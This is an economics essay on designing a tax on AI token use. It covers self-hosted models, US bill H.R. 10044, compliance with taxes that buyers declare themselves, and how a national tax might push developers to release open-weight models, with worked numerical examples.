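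An electricity charge better matches the harm that data centres cause to their neighbours. In Ohio, the utility company AEP told households to expect their bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. State regulators now require large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, so that other customers do not pay for power lines that the data centres never use. Neither this rule nor Virginia's tax on data-centre electricity depends on what the computers are doing, which makes sense when the harm comes from the electricity use itself.

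The main problem with taxing data centres to reach self-hosted use is that much of it happens elsewhere. A law firm's server room and a programmer's gaming computer run on ordinary office or home electricity. A heavy charge on data centres could make these machines more attractive. It would also give data centres a reason to move abroad, which Faivre and Cen regard as an argument for taxing consumption instead.

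### The objection to taxing computing

Many economists would object to all these charges because businesses use computing to produce other things. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government raising revenue should tax what people finally consume and not what businesses use to produce it. Suppose an insurer can process a batch of claims with $100 of computing or $120 of clerical work. A $30 tax on computing would make it choose the clerks. The country would spend $20 more in resources on the same work, and the government would collect nothing. A tax on the insurance policy would raise money without affecting the choice between computing and clerks.

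Korinek and Lockwood (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They advise against taxing the computing that businesses use in production as long as people remain the main consumers of the economy's output. They think a compute tax would become important only if autonomous AI systems began to consume much of that output. In their shorter article, they compare taxing compute now to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Korinek is an unpaid member of an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.

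The insurance example changes if the computing also causes $30 of expected harm to other people. Computing then has a full cost of $130, so the clerks are cheaper, and the tax leads the insurer to choose them. Without the tax, the insurer would choose computing because other people would bear the $30.

Korinek and Lockwood do not dispute this. Their working paper is about raising revenue, and they say in a footnote that they leave out taxes meant to steer behaviour, including taxes on AI's social harms and existential risks. They summarize standard tax theory as recommending taxes on activities that harm others, because these taxes can make the economy more efficient. They also describe research by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in which taxes on robots encourage companies to develop technology that helps workers instead of replacing them, and say similar reasoning holds for compute taxes.

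Other opponents have paid less attention to the distinction. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) traces the idea of a compute tax to Bill Gates's 2017 proposal to tax robots, which was mainly about lost jobs and lost revenue. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* considers a tax that would discourage AI use, as cigarette taxes discourage smoking, but it too focuses mainly on job losses. It argues that the lost innovation would far outweigh the benefit, without estimating either. It also supports its case with Korinek and Lockwood's comparison with steel, although they made it in an analysis of how to raise revenue.

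The objection remains strong where a levy falls on harmless work. A weather service that paid an extra $60,000 per chip with no refund might buy fewer chips and produce poorer forecasts, with no reduction in harm to offset the loss. The same applies to a levy on gaming cards that never run a language model.

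## Could the people and firms that run the models be taxed?

A government could tax most businesses that run models, but it would collect very little from individuals and nothing from criminals. A tax on deployers, the people and firms that run models, tracks harm more closely than a levy on chips or downloads because it rises with use. But anyone who runs a model for themselves would have to report their own use. Experience with taxes that buyers declare themselves suggests that companies would pay much of what they owe and households almost none.

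### Three kinds of deployer

Faivre and Cen distinguish the taxpayer, who owes a tax, from the remitter, who sends the money to the government. Under a sales tax, the customer owes the money and the shop remits it. Collection is easy because the shop is passing on somebody else's money and its sales records show how much it should have collected.

A domestic token tax would cover a company that sells access to an open model like any other provider. Some sellers are less obvious, such as a software company that charges lawyers $200 a month for a contract-checking tool that runs DeepSeek's weights in the background. Its invoices wouldn't list tokens, but it could count the tokens it processes. To cover such companies, the law would have to tax running a model for customers as well as selling tokens.

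A firm that runs a model for its own work would both owe the tax and remit it, so a law firm with DeepSeek's weights on its servers would have to report its own use.

Individuals have the same problem on a much smaller scale. A personal computer that writes 50 tokens a second and runs a model 5% of the time produces about 6.6 million tokens a month. At 50 cents per million, its owner would owe about $39 a year, and checking the return would probably cost the government more than that.

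Most published proposals would tax businesses. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) groups 34 possible taxes by who would pay them. The groups include data-centre operators, chip importers, AI companies, employers and business users of AI, but there is no group for people who run models at home.

### H.R. 10044

One bill in the US Congress would charge some firms that run open models themselves. Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, on 6 August 2026. The official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), lists its purposes as taxing "artificial intelligence token usage" and creating a Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. The bill is meant to protect jobs rather than to tax AI risk. Its sponsors belong to the minority party in the House, so it has little chance of passing in this Congress, but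 it shows the problems lawmakers face in taxing tokens that nobody sells.

According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a service that tracks legislation, the tax would apply to those who develop, sell access to or modify certain large foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that others build on. The Treasury would charge each company either 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processed or 3% of what it received for AI services plus certain dealings with affiliated companies, whichever is larger.

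Those starting rates apply while unemployment, including people who have given up looking for work, is 5% or less, and they increase when unemployment is higher. This makes sense for a fund that pays for jobs, but it would be a mistake in an AI risk tax, because an ordinary recession would raise the charge even though the models had become no more dangerous.

In a New York Times interview republished in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), Casar said the two amounts are meant to stop companies "gaming the system" by changing the definition of a token. That is a weaker reason for a second measure here than it would be if the tax were a fixed sum per token. A company that cut its text into half as many tokens would presumably charge twice as much for each, so their total value would stay the same.

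The comparison matters more for companies that give tokens away. A company that sells all its tokens at the market price always owes the 3%. The 2% amount is larger only when a company receives less than two-thirds of its tokens' market value.

| Company | Market value of its tokens | Money received | 2% of token value | 3% of money received | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells every token at the market price | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
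| Gives half its tokens away | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Runs a model only for itself | $1,000,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000, if the law covers it |

The last row matters most for self-hosted use, because a charge set as a percentage of estimated value applies even when there is no price.

### What an unsold token is worth

The value of the tokens could be estimated from the price that hosting companies charge for access to the same weights. At 68 cents per million tokens, the law firm's billion tokens a month would be worth $680, and the 2% tax would be $13.60. The rate would have to be about 74% to match an AI risk tax of 50 cents per million tokens.

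Hosting prices are not always available or easy to apply. Hosts discount repeated text, so an agent that rereads the same files all day processes tokens worth far less than the same number of fresh ones. A firm that has trained the model further on its own documents runs a version that nobody else sells, so there is no hosting price for it.

Tax authorities face this problem when one part of a multinational company supplies another. If no comparable sale exists, they may accept the cost of the supply plus a profit margin. For the law firm, that method would be absurd, because the tax on each token would rise the less the server was used. The server costs $20,000 a month regardless of use, so a month's output of a billion tokens would be valued at more than $20,000, about 30 times the market price.

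Norway has long avoided such arguments over oil. An official board sets a standard price, and companies calculate their taxable income from that price instead of the one they report. Irwin and colleagues cite Norway's practice as a model for AI and propose standard charges for each type of model. A published list of values for the hundred or so most popular open models would settle most disputes. A fixed charge per token would suit an AI risk tax better and require no valuation.

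### Whom the bill leaves out

Under the bill, a company that deploys an open-weight model would pay the tax if it uses the model "to reduce workforce costs", according to Rep. Greg Casar's office in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Sara Jacobs, a co-sponsor, said the bill would tax "certain uses of AI, especially when they lead to job cuts" (quoted in Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*).

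Officials would find it hard to decide which firms meet this condition. An insurer that employs 200 people to answer customers, installs an open model and dismisses 40 of them would clearly owe the tax. A new rival that starts with 160 people and the same model has never dismissed anyone, although the model lowers its wage bill too. Officials would have to estimate how many people the rival would have hired without AI, and only the rival has much information about that.

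A company that uses the model for work it never paid anyone to do would presumably owe nothing. Neither would a private person, whom the sponsors' statement does not mention. According to PRIA, the bill also excludes some research and nonprofit uses. Cuban's plan deliberately exempts personal devices, while this bill would leave them untaxed because it is aimed at employers.

Whether a firm has replaced workers would be a nearly useless condition for an AI risk tax. A small company might let an open model operate its computer systems unsupervised without dismissing anyone, while a call centre might replace half its staff with a model that can only tell callers the opening hours. Only the call centre would pay, though the small company's use is much more likely to harm outsiders.

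### An audit that relies on cloud companies

Even if the rule on who owes the tax is clear, someone has to check the count. In the most detailed proposal, Irwin and colleagues recommend that cloud companies audit it.

The cloud company first checks the number of tokens that the AI company reported against its own logs. If it cannot verify the figure, it applies a standard charge based on the average number of tokens that a model of that type uses to answer a request. If that fails too, the AI company has to show independent auditors how its model produces text.

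The proposal assumes the AI company will try to cheat. The same sentence can be cut into tokens in several valid ways, so the company could bill customers for a long version and report a short one. It could also run a cheaper model than it claims to. Some models write long reasoning that neither customers nor auditors see, and the company could leave it out of its report.

Irwin and colleagues admit that the first two stages do not work yet, because nobody has a reliable method of counting tokens from outside the model or of setting the standard charges. For now, every check would need the third stage, which companies will resist because it exposes their trade secrets. The proposal is also weak when one company owns both leading models and a cloud business, as Google does. It applies the same duties to the combined company, so the taxpayer would write the outside record itself, and that record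 would have little value as a check.

Firms that run models on their own machines have no cloud company to check them, so Irwin and colleagues leave self-hosting to future research. They suggest a chip register and on-chip checks, but officials would also need a way to find out which companies use AI for work.

The gap is narrower for firms that rent servers. According to Irwin and colleagues, large cloud companies already collect data on how much computing each customer uses and whether it is training models or running them. Machine hours alone would not show how many tokens a customer produced, and Irwin and colleagues want the law to require token counts as well. If that proved practical, a firm that runs DeepSeek's downloaded weights on a rented server would be nearly as visible as one that buys access, but a firm that uses its own servers would remain invisible.

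The proposal's exemptions are also hard to reconcile with its concern about self-hosting. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. They would also exempt AI companies with revenue below a threshold. A firm that uses AI for its own work is not a final consumer and has no AI revenue, so it would seem to owe nothing, whether it bought the AI or ran the model itself. An AI risk tax has to include business use, so the missing record matters much more for it than for the tax Irwin and colleagues propose.

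### Why a tax on purchases favours in-house AI

If a government taxes the AI that firms buy but not the AI they run themselves, it rewards firms large enough to stop buying. Faivre and Cen warned that a tax on bought computing would lead large companies to build their own data centres, and the same reasoning applies to tokens. The AI Daily Brief similarly argued that token taxes in general would lead large companies to negotiate discounts, reserve capacity and self-host, and so strengthen their lead over smaller ones. Discounts would not reduce a fixed charge per token, but the point about self-hosting is right.

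Suppose the tax is $1 per million tokens, high enough to make self-hosting worthwhile for some firms. A large insurer uses 20 billion tokens a month and a small one uses 2 billion. Both can buy tokens at 68 cents per million before tax, or run a server that costs $20,000 a month plus 30 cents per million tokens.

| | Large insurer | Small insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Buys, no tax | $13,600 | $1,360 |
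| Buys, with the tax | $33,600 | $3,360 |
| Runs its own server, untaxed | $26,000 | $20,600 |
| Cheapest choice with the tax | Its own server | Buying |
| Tax paid | $0 | $2,000 |

The large insurer pays no tax, although the government estimates that it causes $20,000 of expected harm a month, ten times as much as its competitor. It also spends $12,400 more than the work would cost at a hosting company, and the extra spending does nothing but avoid the tax. At a tax of 50 cents per million, neither insurer would switch, so the problem grows as the rate rises.

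Charging firms for their own use would remove the advantage. The large insurer's server would then cost $46,000 including tax, and the insurer would go back to the hosting company. A charge on own use could therefore succeed even if it raised almost no money, because its main effect would be to keep firms buying from sellers who are easy to tax.

VAT law has a precedent for taxing what a firm produces for its own use. A bank generally can't reclaim VAT on what it buys, so it has a reason to do work in-house instead of buying it from a taxed supplier. To prevent distorted competition, EU law lets member states treat some of this in-house work as if the business had sold it to itself. Britain once applied such a rule to businesses that printed their own stationery. Tokens would be easier to count than printed stationery, but the tax office would still have to know that a firm was producing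 them.

### Taxes that buyers declare themselves

American states with a sales tax also have a use tax. If a resident buys a $1,000 sofa from an out-of-state seller who does not collect sales tax, the resident owes the same tax directly to the state. Many states put a line for use tax on the income tax return, but typically only about 2% of filers report any. Some states let filers estimate what they owe from an income-based table instead of keeping receipts, but most still leave the line blank. In a 2015 Supreme Court case, Justice Anthony Kennedy cited an estimate that California collected about 4% of the use tax due on purchases from out-of-state sellers.

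Businesses comply with use tax much better. Washington State's tax department, which audits samples of registered companies, has estimated in past studies that they fail to pay roughly a fifth to a quarter of the use tax they owe. That is far worse than the 1% or 2% of sales tax that goes unpaid, but still good for a tax that depends on the buyer's honesty. Companies keep accounts, auditors check their invoices, and accountants who sign false returns risk their careers.

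People report their income far more accurately when someone else also reports it to the tax authority. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans misreport about 1% of income such as wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, and 55% of income that nobody else reports.

In 2010, Colorado passed a law to create such records for the use tax. Retailers that did not collect sales tax had to remind customers that they owed the tax themselves and send the state a list of what each customer had spent. A federal appeals court upheld the law in 2016. A similar law could require model hubs to report which business accounts had downloaded large models. Tax officials could then ask those businesses how much they used the models, which the reports would not show.

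VAT at first seems a more encouraging comparison. When a Belgian law firm buys €680 of AI services from an American provider, the provider charges no Belgian VAT. The firm calculates the 21% itself and reports €142.80 on its own VAT return. Businesses across the EU routinely do this for services from abroad, under a procedure called the reverse charge.

The procedure works largely because declaring the tax usually costs nothing. The law firm enters €142.80 as tax owed and deducts the same amount on the same return as tax on its business expenses, so it has no reason to hide the purchase. Banks, insurers and hospitals generally can't deduct all their VAT, so they do lose money by declaring. They are a better guide to how firms would treat an AI risk tax, which could not be deductible because a deduction would cancel the incentive to use AI less.

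Bray, a critic of AI excise taxes quoted by Bloomberg Government, would prefer to extend VAT to digital services it does not yet cover. The same feature weakens this alternative, because most businesses would deduct the extra VAT and the charge would fall mainly on consumers. A government worried about what businesses do with AI would gain very little from it.

For private individuals, the EU and the American states now rely mainly on sellers and online platforms to collect the tax, rather than on buyers to declare it. This method is not available when a person runs a free model at home.

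A firm's own use of a model would probably be harder to audit than a purchase subject to use tax, because it produces no invoice. But the firm may already have good records. vLLM, a popular program for running models, counts the tokens it reads and writes, and engineers use such counts to decide when to buy another server. The law could require firms to keep these totals for several years, as they already keep receipts.

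Auditors would also have the accounts. If a firm has claimed a tax deduction for an eight-chip server that can produce 20 billion tokens a month but declares only 50 million, an official can ask how it uses the server. There may be an innocent explanation, such as weather simulations or testing, but the firm would have to give one, and lying to an auditor is riskier than omitting usage from a tax return.

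### When the most dangerous users don't declare

People who use a model to write malicious software will not report their tokens, so they would not pay for the harm they cause. The tax can still be corrective for everyone else. A company that lets agents run its computer systems can damage other people's property by accident, and a charge equal to the expected damage gives it a reason to use the agents less or choose a different method.

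The right charge depends on who pays it. Suppose businesses account for 99% of self-hosted tokens and cause 20 cents of expected harm per million, while criminals account for the other 1% and cause $30 per million. The average is about 50 cents. If the government sets the tax at 50 cents and only businesses pay, a business that gains 30 cents per million tokens will stop, although its gain exceeds the 20 cents of harm it causes. The tax would then make the country poorer and prevent no crime, because criminals don't pay it.

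Peter Diamond showed in 1973 that when one tax rate has to cover people who cause different amounts of harm, it should be an average of those harms, weighted by how much each person would cut back in response to the tax. Criminals who never pay do not cut back, so they have no weight, and the rate in the example should be 20 cents. Even if every business paid in full, the tax would apply to only about 40% of the expected harm. Policing, better computer security and any safeguards that remain in the models would have to address the rest.

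Faivre and Cen point out that corrective taxes also work poorly when the government cannot adjust them to everything that affects the expected harm. Two firms may declare the same number of tokens even though one has a person approve every action its agents take and the other has nobody watching. The careful firm is also more likely to fill in its return honestly. If careless firms declare half their tokens and careful firms declare all of them, the tax falls most heavily on the firms whose behavior least needs correcting.

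A tax could even raise some firms' risk per token, because a firm that leaves a hosting company to avoid the tax also loses that company's monitoring. This is a strong argument for taxing AI that firms run themselves at the same rate as AI they buy, even if compliance is mediocre, because a firm that expects to pay either way has no tax reason to leave.

### Whether business deployers are enough

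The best argument for taxing only businesses is that they probably account for most of the lawful use that a tax could influence. Users who need enough tokens to justify their own server, which means billions a month, usually have employees, accountants and assets to lose. Individuals with gaming computers are the hardest to tax, but each can produce comparatively few tokens. A computer that wrote 50 tokens a second day and night would produce about 131 million a month.

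The government could, for example, exempt anyone who ran less than a billion tokens a month, so that no household with one such computer would have to file a return. At 50 cents per million tokens, the largest exempt user would avoid about $6,000 of tax a year. Officials would have to add together the use of companies under common ownership, or a firm could avoid the tax by dividing its servers among subsidiaries.

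Other taxes work despite similar exceptions. American households may brew a limited amount of beer for their own use without paying excise duty, while commercial brewers still pay it. The European Commission estimated that the 50-tonne exemption from the EU's carbon border charge would release about 90% of importers while keeping 99% of the emissions covered. Nobody has comparable figures for self-hosted AI, but its use may be similarly concentrated, since one busy server produces as much as about 150 of those personal computers running nonstop.

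A business-only tax is also reasonable if accidents are the main concern, because the firms that cause accidents are often easy to find. The break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's test, for example, was harm from a company that such a tax could reach, although a charge of 50 cents per million tokens would hardly have prevented it.

The argument is much weaker if small models become dangerous, because the threshold would exempt nearly everyone who runs them. The app maker that builds a small model into its product to escape $1 million a month in token tax would also go untaxed, because each customer would be the deployer and would fall below the threshold. The law could treat the app maker as the deployer and tax it on its customers' total use, but the app would then have to report that use to the company. Many customers would dislike that, and an app that works offline might report nothing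 for months.

Work done abroad is another gap. A company in another country can run DeepSeek's weights on its own server and sell finished contract summaries to the law firm. The law firm has bought legal work rather than AI, so neither a border adjustment on tokens nor a tax on deployers would apply. The EU's carbon charge likewise covers steel but not most of the products that foreign factories make from steel. To close the gap for AI, the importer would have to find out how many tokens went into each summary, which only the foreign supplier could tell it.

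## Would one country's tax push developers to release their models openly?

One country's tax would probably push few developers into publishing their weights. A developer that publishes a model gives up paid sales worldwide, while the tax reduces its profit only in the country that charges it. The tax could change the decision only for developers that were already close to publishing, though a tax in a large market would affect more of them. So far, competition seems to have influenced decisions to publish far more than regulation has. Charging developers when they release their weights could offset the tax's incentive to publish, but only for companies with assets or business in the taxing country.

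### When publishing pays

If a company publishes a model's weights instead of only selling access, some customers will run the model themselves without paying the tax, and the company may earn money in other ways. A tax meant to reduce risk could therefore lead companies to release more models openly, putting them beyond anyone's control.

Some invented numbers show when this would happen. A developer sells 100 trillion tokens a month through a closed model, 20 trillion of them (H) in the taxing country and 80 trillion (A) abroad. It keeps a margin m of $1 on every million tokens after paying to run the model. It bears the whole tax t on its sales in the taxing country, so its monthly profit, in millions of dollars, is

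(m − t)H + mA

Once the weights are public, other companies can sell access to the same model. The developer keeps only a share k of its old profit, here 20%, from customers who stay. It also gains other income B, for example from cloud services or from investors who like to see a model widely used. Publishing pays when the new income exceeds the profit the developer gives up:

B > (1 − k)[(m − t)H + mA]

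Without a tax, the developer earns $100 million a month and would lose $80 million of it by publishing. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens cuts its profit in the taxing country from $20 million to $10 million, and its total profit to $90 million. Publishing would then cost it 80% of that, or $72 million. If B is $72 million, the developer is indifferent at a tax of 50 cents and publishes at any higher tax.

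If B is $40 million, no tax would make the developer publish its model. A $1 tax would take its whole margin in the country, and a higher one would make it stop selling there. It would still earn $80 million a month abroad, and it would lose $64 million of that by publishing.

The size of the taxing market makes a large difference. In each row of this table, the developer sells the same 100 trillion tokens. The figures show how much other income it needs before publishing the model pays.

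| Share of sales in the taxing country | No tax | Tax of 50 cents | Tax that takes the whole margin there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $80 million | $79.2 million | $78.4 million |
| 20% | $80 million | $72 million | $64 million |
| 50% | $80 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| 100% (every country taxes) | $80 million | $40 million | $0 |

A 50-cent tax changes the decision only for developers whose other income falls between the first two dollar figures in a table row. For a small country, that range is so narrow that there may be no developers in it. If every country charged the tax, even the developer with $40 million of other income would be close to publishing its model. An international agreement on a tax that doesn't cover self-hosted use would therefore push developers harder toward open release.

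The tax lowers the income a developer needs to make open release worthwhile. The percentage reduction equals the tax divided by the profit margin, times the taxing country's share of sales. With a 50-cent tax and a 20% share, the reduction is 10% if the margin is $1, but only 2% if the margin is $5. The most capable models usually have the highest margins, so a modest tax is least likely to push developers to openly release the models that worry people most.

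### Where the numbers could mislead

The assumption that the developer bears the whole tax matters most. The price table in the first section assumed instead that sellers add the whole tax to their prices. Faivre and Cen explain that a tax on AI activity generally reduces both the quantity sold and the gains of the firms that sell it, so developers and buyers would usually share the tax.

If the developer raised its price by the full 50 cents and lost a tenth of its customers in the country, it would lose $2 million a month instead of $10 million. Publishing would then be profitable only with other income above $78.4 million, so the developer with $72 million would keep its model closed. A border adjustment makes it easier to pass the tax on to customers, because foreign sellers of hosted AI have to charge it too. It therefore reduces the pressure to publish, even though it does not apply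 to the downloads themselves.

A government could instead increase the pressure by exempting open models, as Mark Cuban proposed for his token tax. In the calculation above, the developer still pays tax on the sales it keeps after publishing. If those sales were exempt, the developer with $72 million of other income would switch at 40 cents instead of 50. Companies that host the weights would also be exempt, so the open model would be cheaper than its taxed rivals.

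The calculation also assumes that a company decides only once whether to publish, but developers often publish a model after selling it for a while. Competition usually lowers the margin as a model ages. Suppose the margin starts at $1 and falls by 5 cents a month, and B is $40 million. Without the tax, publishing pays once the margin drops below 50 cents, after ten months. With a 50-cent tax on a fifth of the sales, it pays once the margin drops below 60 cents, after eight months. So a tax that wouldn't lead a developer to publish its newest model might still lead it to publish an ageing one two months earlier. The gap would be smaller if the income from publishing also fell with age, which it probably does because fewer people want an old model.

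### Two formal models

Economists have not published a model of exactly this question, but two come close. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), one company develops a general model and another adapts it for a particular use, and they bargain over the revenue. A regulator decides how open a model has to be to count as open, on a scale θ from 0 to 1, and fines the developer p if it falls short. The developer keeps the model closed as long as

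p < θ(δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁)

Here α₀ is the performance of the original model and α₁ its performance after adaptation. The first two terms are the developer's costs of openness, its share δ of the revenue and the expense of documenting and releasing the model. The last two are its gains, a better reputation (ε) and lower hosting costs (c), since users run the model themselves. The condition has the same structure as the one above, with a fine in place of the tax.

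Suppose θ and δ are both 0.5, ε is 0.15, c is 0.01 and adaptation barely improves the model. A model with a performance of 1 stays closed until the fine reaches about 0.67, and one with a performance of 5 until about 3.35. Qiu and colleagues conclude that developers of strong models may treat a fine as a business expense. If the fine and the required openness are both too high, the developer withdraws from the market. With weak models, a fine can leave both companies better off, because the second company improves the open model enough to increase the total they share.

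Qiu and colleagues treat openness as desirable and say that a regulator would also have to consider safety. Someone worried about leakage could instead be reassured by their result that strong models stay closed. But they model a fixed fine in a single market, whereas a token tax grows with sales and doesn't affect sales abroad.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a developer that chooses its price and its openness together. A customer company that adapts a model learns how to work with it, which makes the customer less likely to leave. But the more the developer reveals, the easier it becomes for the customer to adapt a rival's model later. When the customer learns little, the developer does best to reveal everything, charge a high fee and let the customer leave. When the customer learns more, the developer withholds information to keep the customer.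 At still higher levels of learning, it cuts its fee and opens up again.

Xu and colleagues studied a subsidy for using models, not a tax. In their model, a small subsidy can move a developer from holding information back to full openness, but it can also lead a developer that charged a low fee to raise it by more than the subsidy and reveal less. A tax is a negative subsidy, so it might also push some developers toward openness and others away from it. Xu and colleagues define openness to include documentation and tools as well as weights, and a fully open developer in their model can still charge a fee. Their results therefore apply more to how freely companies share information than to free downloads.

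### Why Chinese developers publish

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, for reasons unrelated to any foreign tax. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) suggests that publishing suits Chinese firms competing under trade restrictions. A foreign company that would never send its documents to a server in China can run Chinese weights on its own machines. Chip restrictions also make it hard for a Chinese developer to run its models for users worldwide.

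Government policy encourages publication too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the decision to release weights when rivals can supply substitutes, describes China as supporting open-source ecosystems at home and building open-source communities abroad, especially in poorer countries. In a 2024 interview, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, gave other reasons for publishing. He said that the advantage of keeping a model closed is temporary, and that publishing helps a company appeal to talented engineers.

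In this calculation, these companies have little foreign profit to give up and a good deal to gain. They already publish their models without a tax, so a tax would not change their decision. B can come from cloud revenue. Xu and colleagues note that Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and charges companies that run them on its cloud.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares two Chinese models, R1 and Kimi K3, which Moonshot released eighteen months later. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 in January 2025, when OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Anyone could host R1's weights, so competition limited the price to roughly the cost of renting chips, which implies that the developer kept little (a small k). Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and had to stop taking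 new subscribers for a time because it could not serve them all. A company can apparently still find plenty of paying customers for a model it gives away, at least when the model is too big for most of them to run.

Taboga also looked at share prices in the two days around K3's release. Zhipu AI fell 35.1% and MiniMax 17.1%, while Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models, lost at most slightly more than 1%, and Xiaomi gained. Zhipu and MiniMax depend on selling models, whereas the other three have large businesses besides AI. Other news may have affected prices on the same days, including a fall in semiconductor shares, and Taboga does not claim that K3 caused the losses. But the pattern fits the idea that a free rival hurts the companies with the least other income.

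One company's release can therefore do more than a tax to push others to publish. Suppose a free rival cuts the margin of the developer in the illustration from $1 to 80 cents. Without any tax, the other income it needs before publishing falls from $80 million to $64 million, twice the drop caused by the 50-cent tax. The developer with $72 million would publish at once. Something like this may have happened after R1. According to Taboga, American developers responded partly by publishing open-weight models of their own.

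### Meta's changes of mind

Meta has repeatedly changed its mind about openness. It began the Llama series in February 2023 and published weights for each generation, while its rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* quotes a statement from Meta saying that it benefits when other firms build on its software, because the software often becomes a standard and Meta can more easily bring their improvements into its own products.

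Meta then moved towards closed models. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signalled that it would not publish all of its most advanced models (Bellan, 2025, *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*). In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark through its own apps and a paid service, without downloadable weights.

Meta reversed course again that August. On 10 August it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop, under a licence that allows almost any use, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The same day it promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier, and it did so on 15 October.

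Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, suggests several motives. Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, Chinese open models were catching up, and the company wanted to reassure investors and win political support. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, sees the move mainly as a way to get Meta's models onto hardware that Meta does not control. The two reversals took little more than a year, and neither involved a tax.

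Meta looks close to the threshold, because it earns most of its money from advertising and would lose little by giving up token sales. But for the same reason, a tax on those sales would cost it little. A per-unit tax would also apply to every answer from Meta's free assistant, and publishing the weights would not avoid it, because people would keep using the assistant in Meta's apps.

Meta also has not given up on selling entirely. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a licence with "limited commercial terms" under which many developers, though apparently not all, can use the model for free. If large companies have to pay Meta for a licence, that is a sale a government could tax.

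OpenAI published its first language model, GPT-1, but kept the weights closed from GPT-3 onwards (*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, 2025). In August 2025 it published the gpt-oss models but kept its flagship models closed. Google also publishes weaker models and sells its strongest ones. This is roughly what Qiu and colleagues predict, and it suggests that a tax would mostly affect which second-tier models companies publish, and how soon.

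### The European Union's relief for open models

The EU has already given developers a legal reason to release their models openly. Its AI Act exempts many AI systems under free and open-source licences, and developers of open general-purpose models do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. They still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

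According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), the relief applies only if the licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) notes that putting a model on an open repository such as Hugging Face does not count as making money from it, but a developer that charges for an open-source product can lose the relief.

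The relief does not cover models that the Act classes as a systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and training Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times that. The relief is therefore unavailable for the models that an AI risk tax would mainly target.

The saving is also small. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, and the documentation that open developers avoid is only part of that. Even if the developer in the illustration saved the whole amount every month, it would publish only if its other income was already within about half a percent of the $80 million it needs. If few companies open their models because of the Act, that is weak evidence of how they would respond to a tax that costs them $10 million a month.

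Yew and colleagues found little documented evidence of how firms have responded to the Act, so they described how firms could exploit the exemption. A company could withhold key documentation, attach a restrictive licence or publish a model that hardly anyone can afford to run, and still claim the benefits of being open.

If open models were exempt from the tax, a developer could publish weights that need several data-centre servers to run, sell hosted access to nearly everyone and pay no tax on those sales. A government can avoid this by taxing every sale of hosted access, whatever the licence on the weights.

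### Licences that leave out a territory

A developer might also respond to a regulation by releasing its model everywhere except where the regulation applies. Meta's Llama 4 licence, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, withholds rights to the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people who live in the EU and companies whose main place of business is there. Europeans may still use products that other companies build with those models. When Meta held back an earlier multimodal model in 2024, it blamed unpredictable European regulation. Tencent's licence for some of its Hunyuan models excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

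These exclusions mean that regulation can also make a model less open where the regulation applies. The exclusions would help a tax authority somewhat, because a European company with a legal department would not build on weights it has no right to use. But an individual in Lyon can download the same file as easily as one in Boston.

The opposite licence would be more troublesome. A developer could let only residents of the taxing country use the weights for free and keep charging everyone else. If foreign customers respected the licence, the developer would keep its $80 million abroad and, at a 50-cent tax, lose only 80% of the $10 million it earns in the taxing country. Publishing would then be worthwhile if it brought in more than $8 million a month in other income, instead of $72 million.

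No developer appears to have tried this, and there are reasons to doubt it would work. Publishing to a single country would bring in much less other income, and foreign hosting companies and criminals would have the weights within hours. Relying on a licence to protect $80 million a month would be a considerable risk.

### Charging the developer at release

The direct solution is to charge the developer when it publishes the model. The charge should equal the tax that the government expects to lose on self-hosted use. In the illustration, the developer gives up sales of 16 trillion tokens a month in the taxing country after publishing. Suppose customers who use a quarter of those tokens run the model themselves, and the rest buy from hosting companies, which pay the tax. At 50 cents per million tokens, the government loses $2 million a month in tax on the 4 trillion self-hosted tokens.

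With this charge, the developer with $72 million of other income would publish only if the tax exceeded about 67 cents, instead of 50. The charge would remove only part of the incentive to publish, but it doesn't need to remove all of it, because the hosting companies now pay tax on the other 12 trillion tokens.

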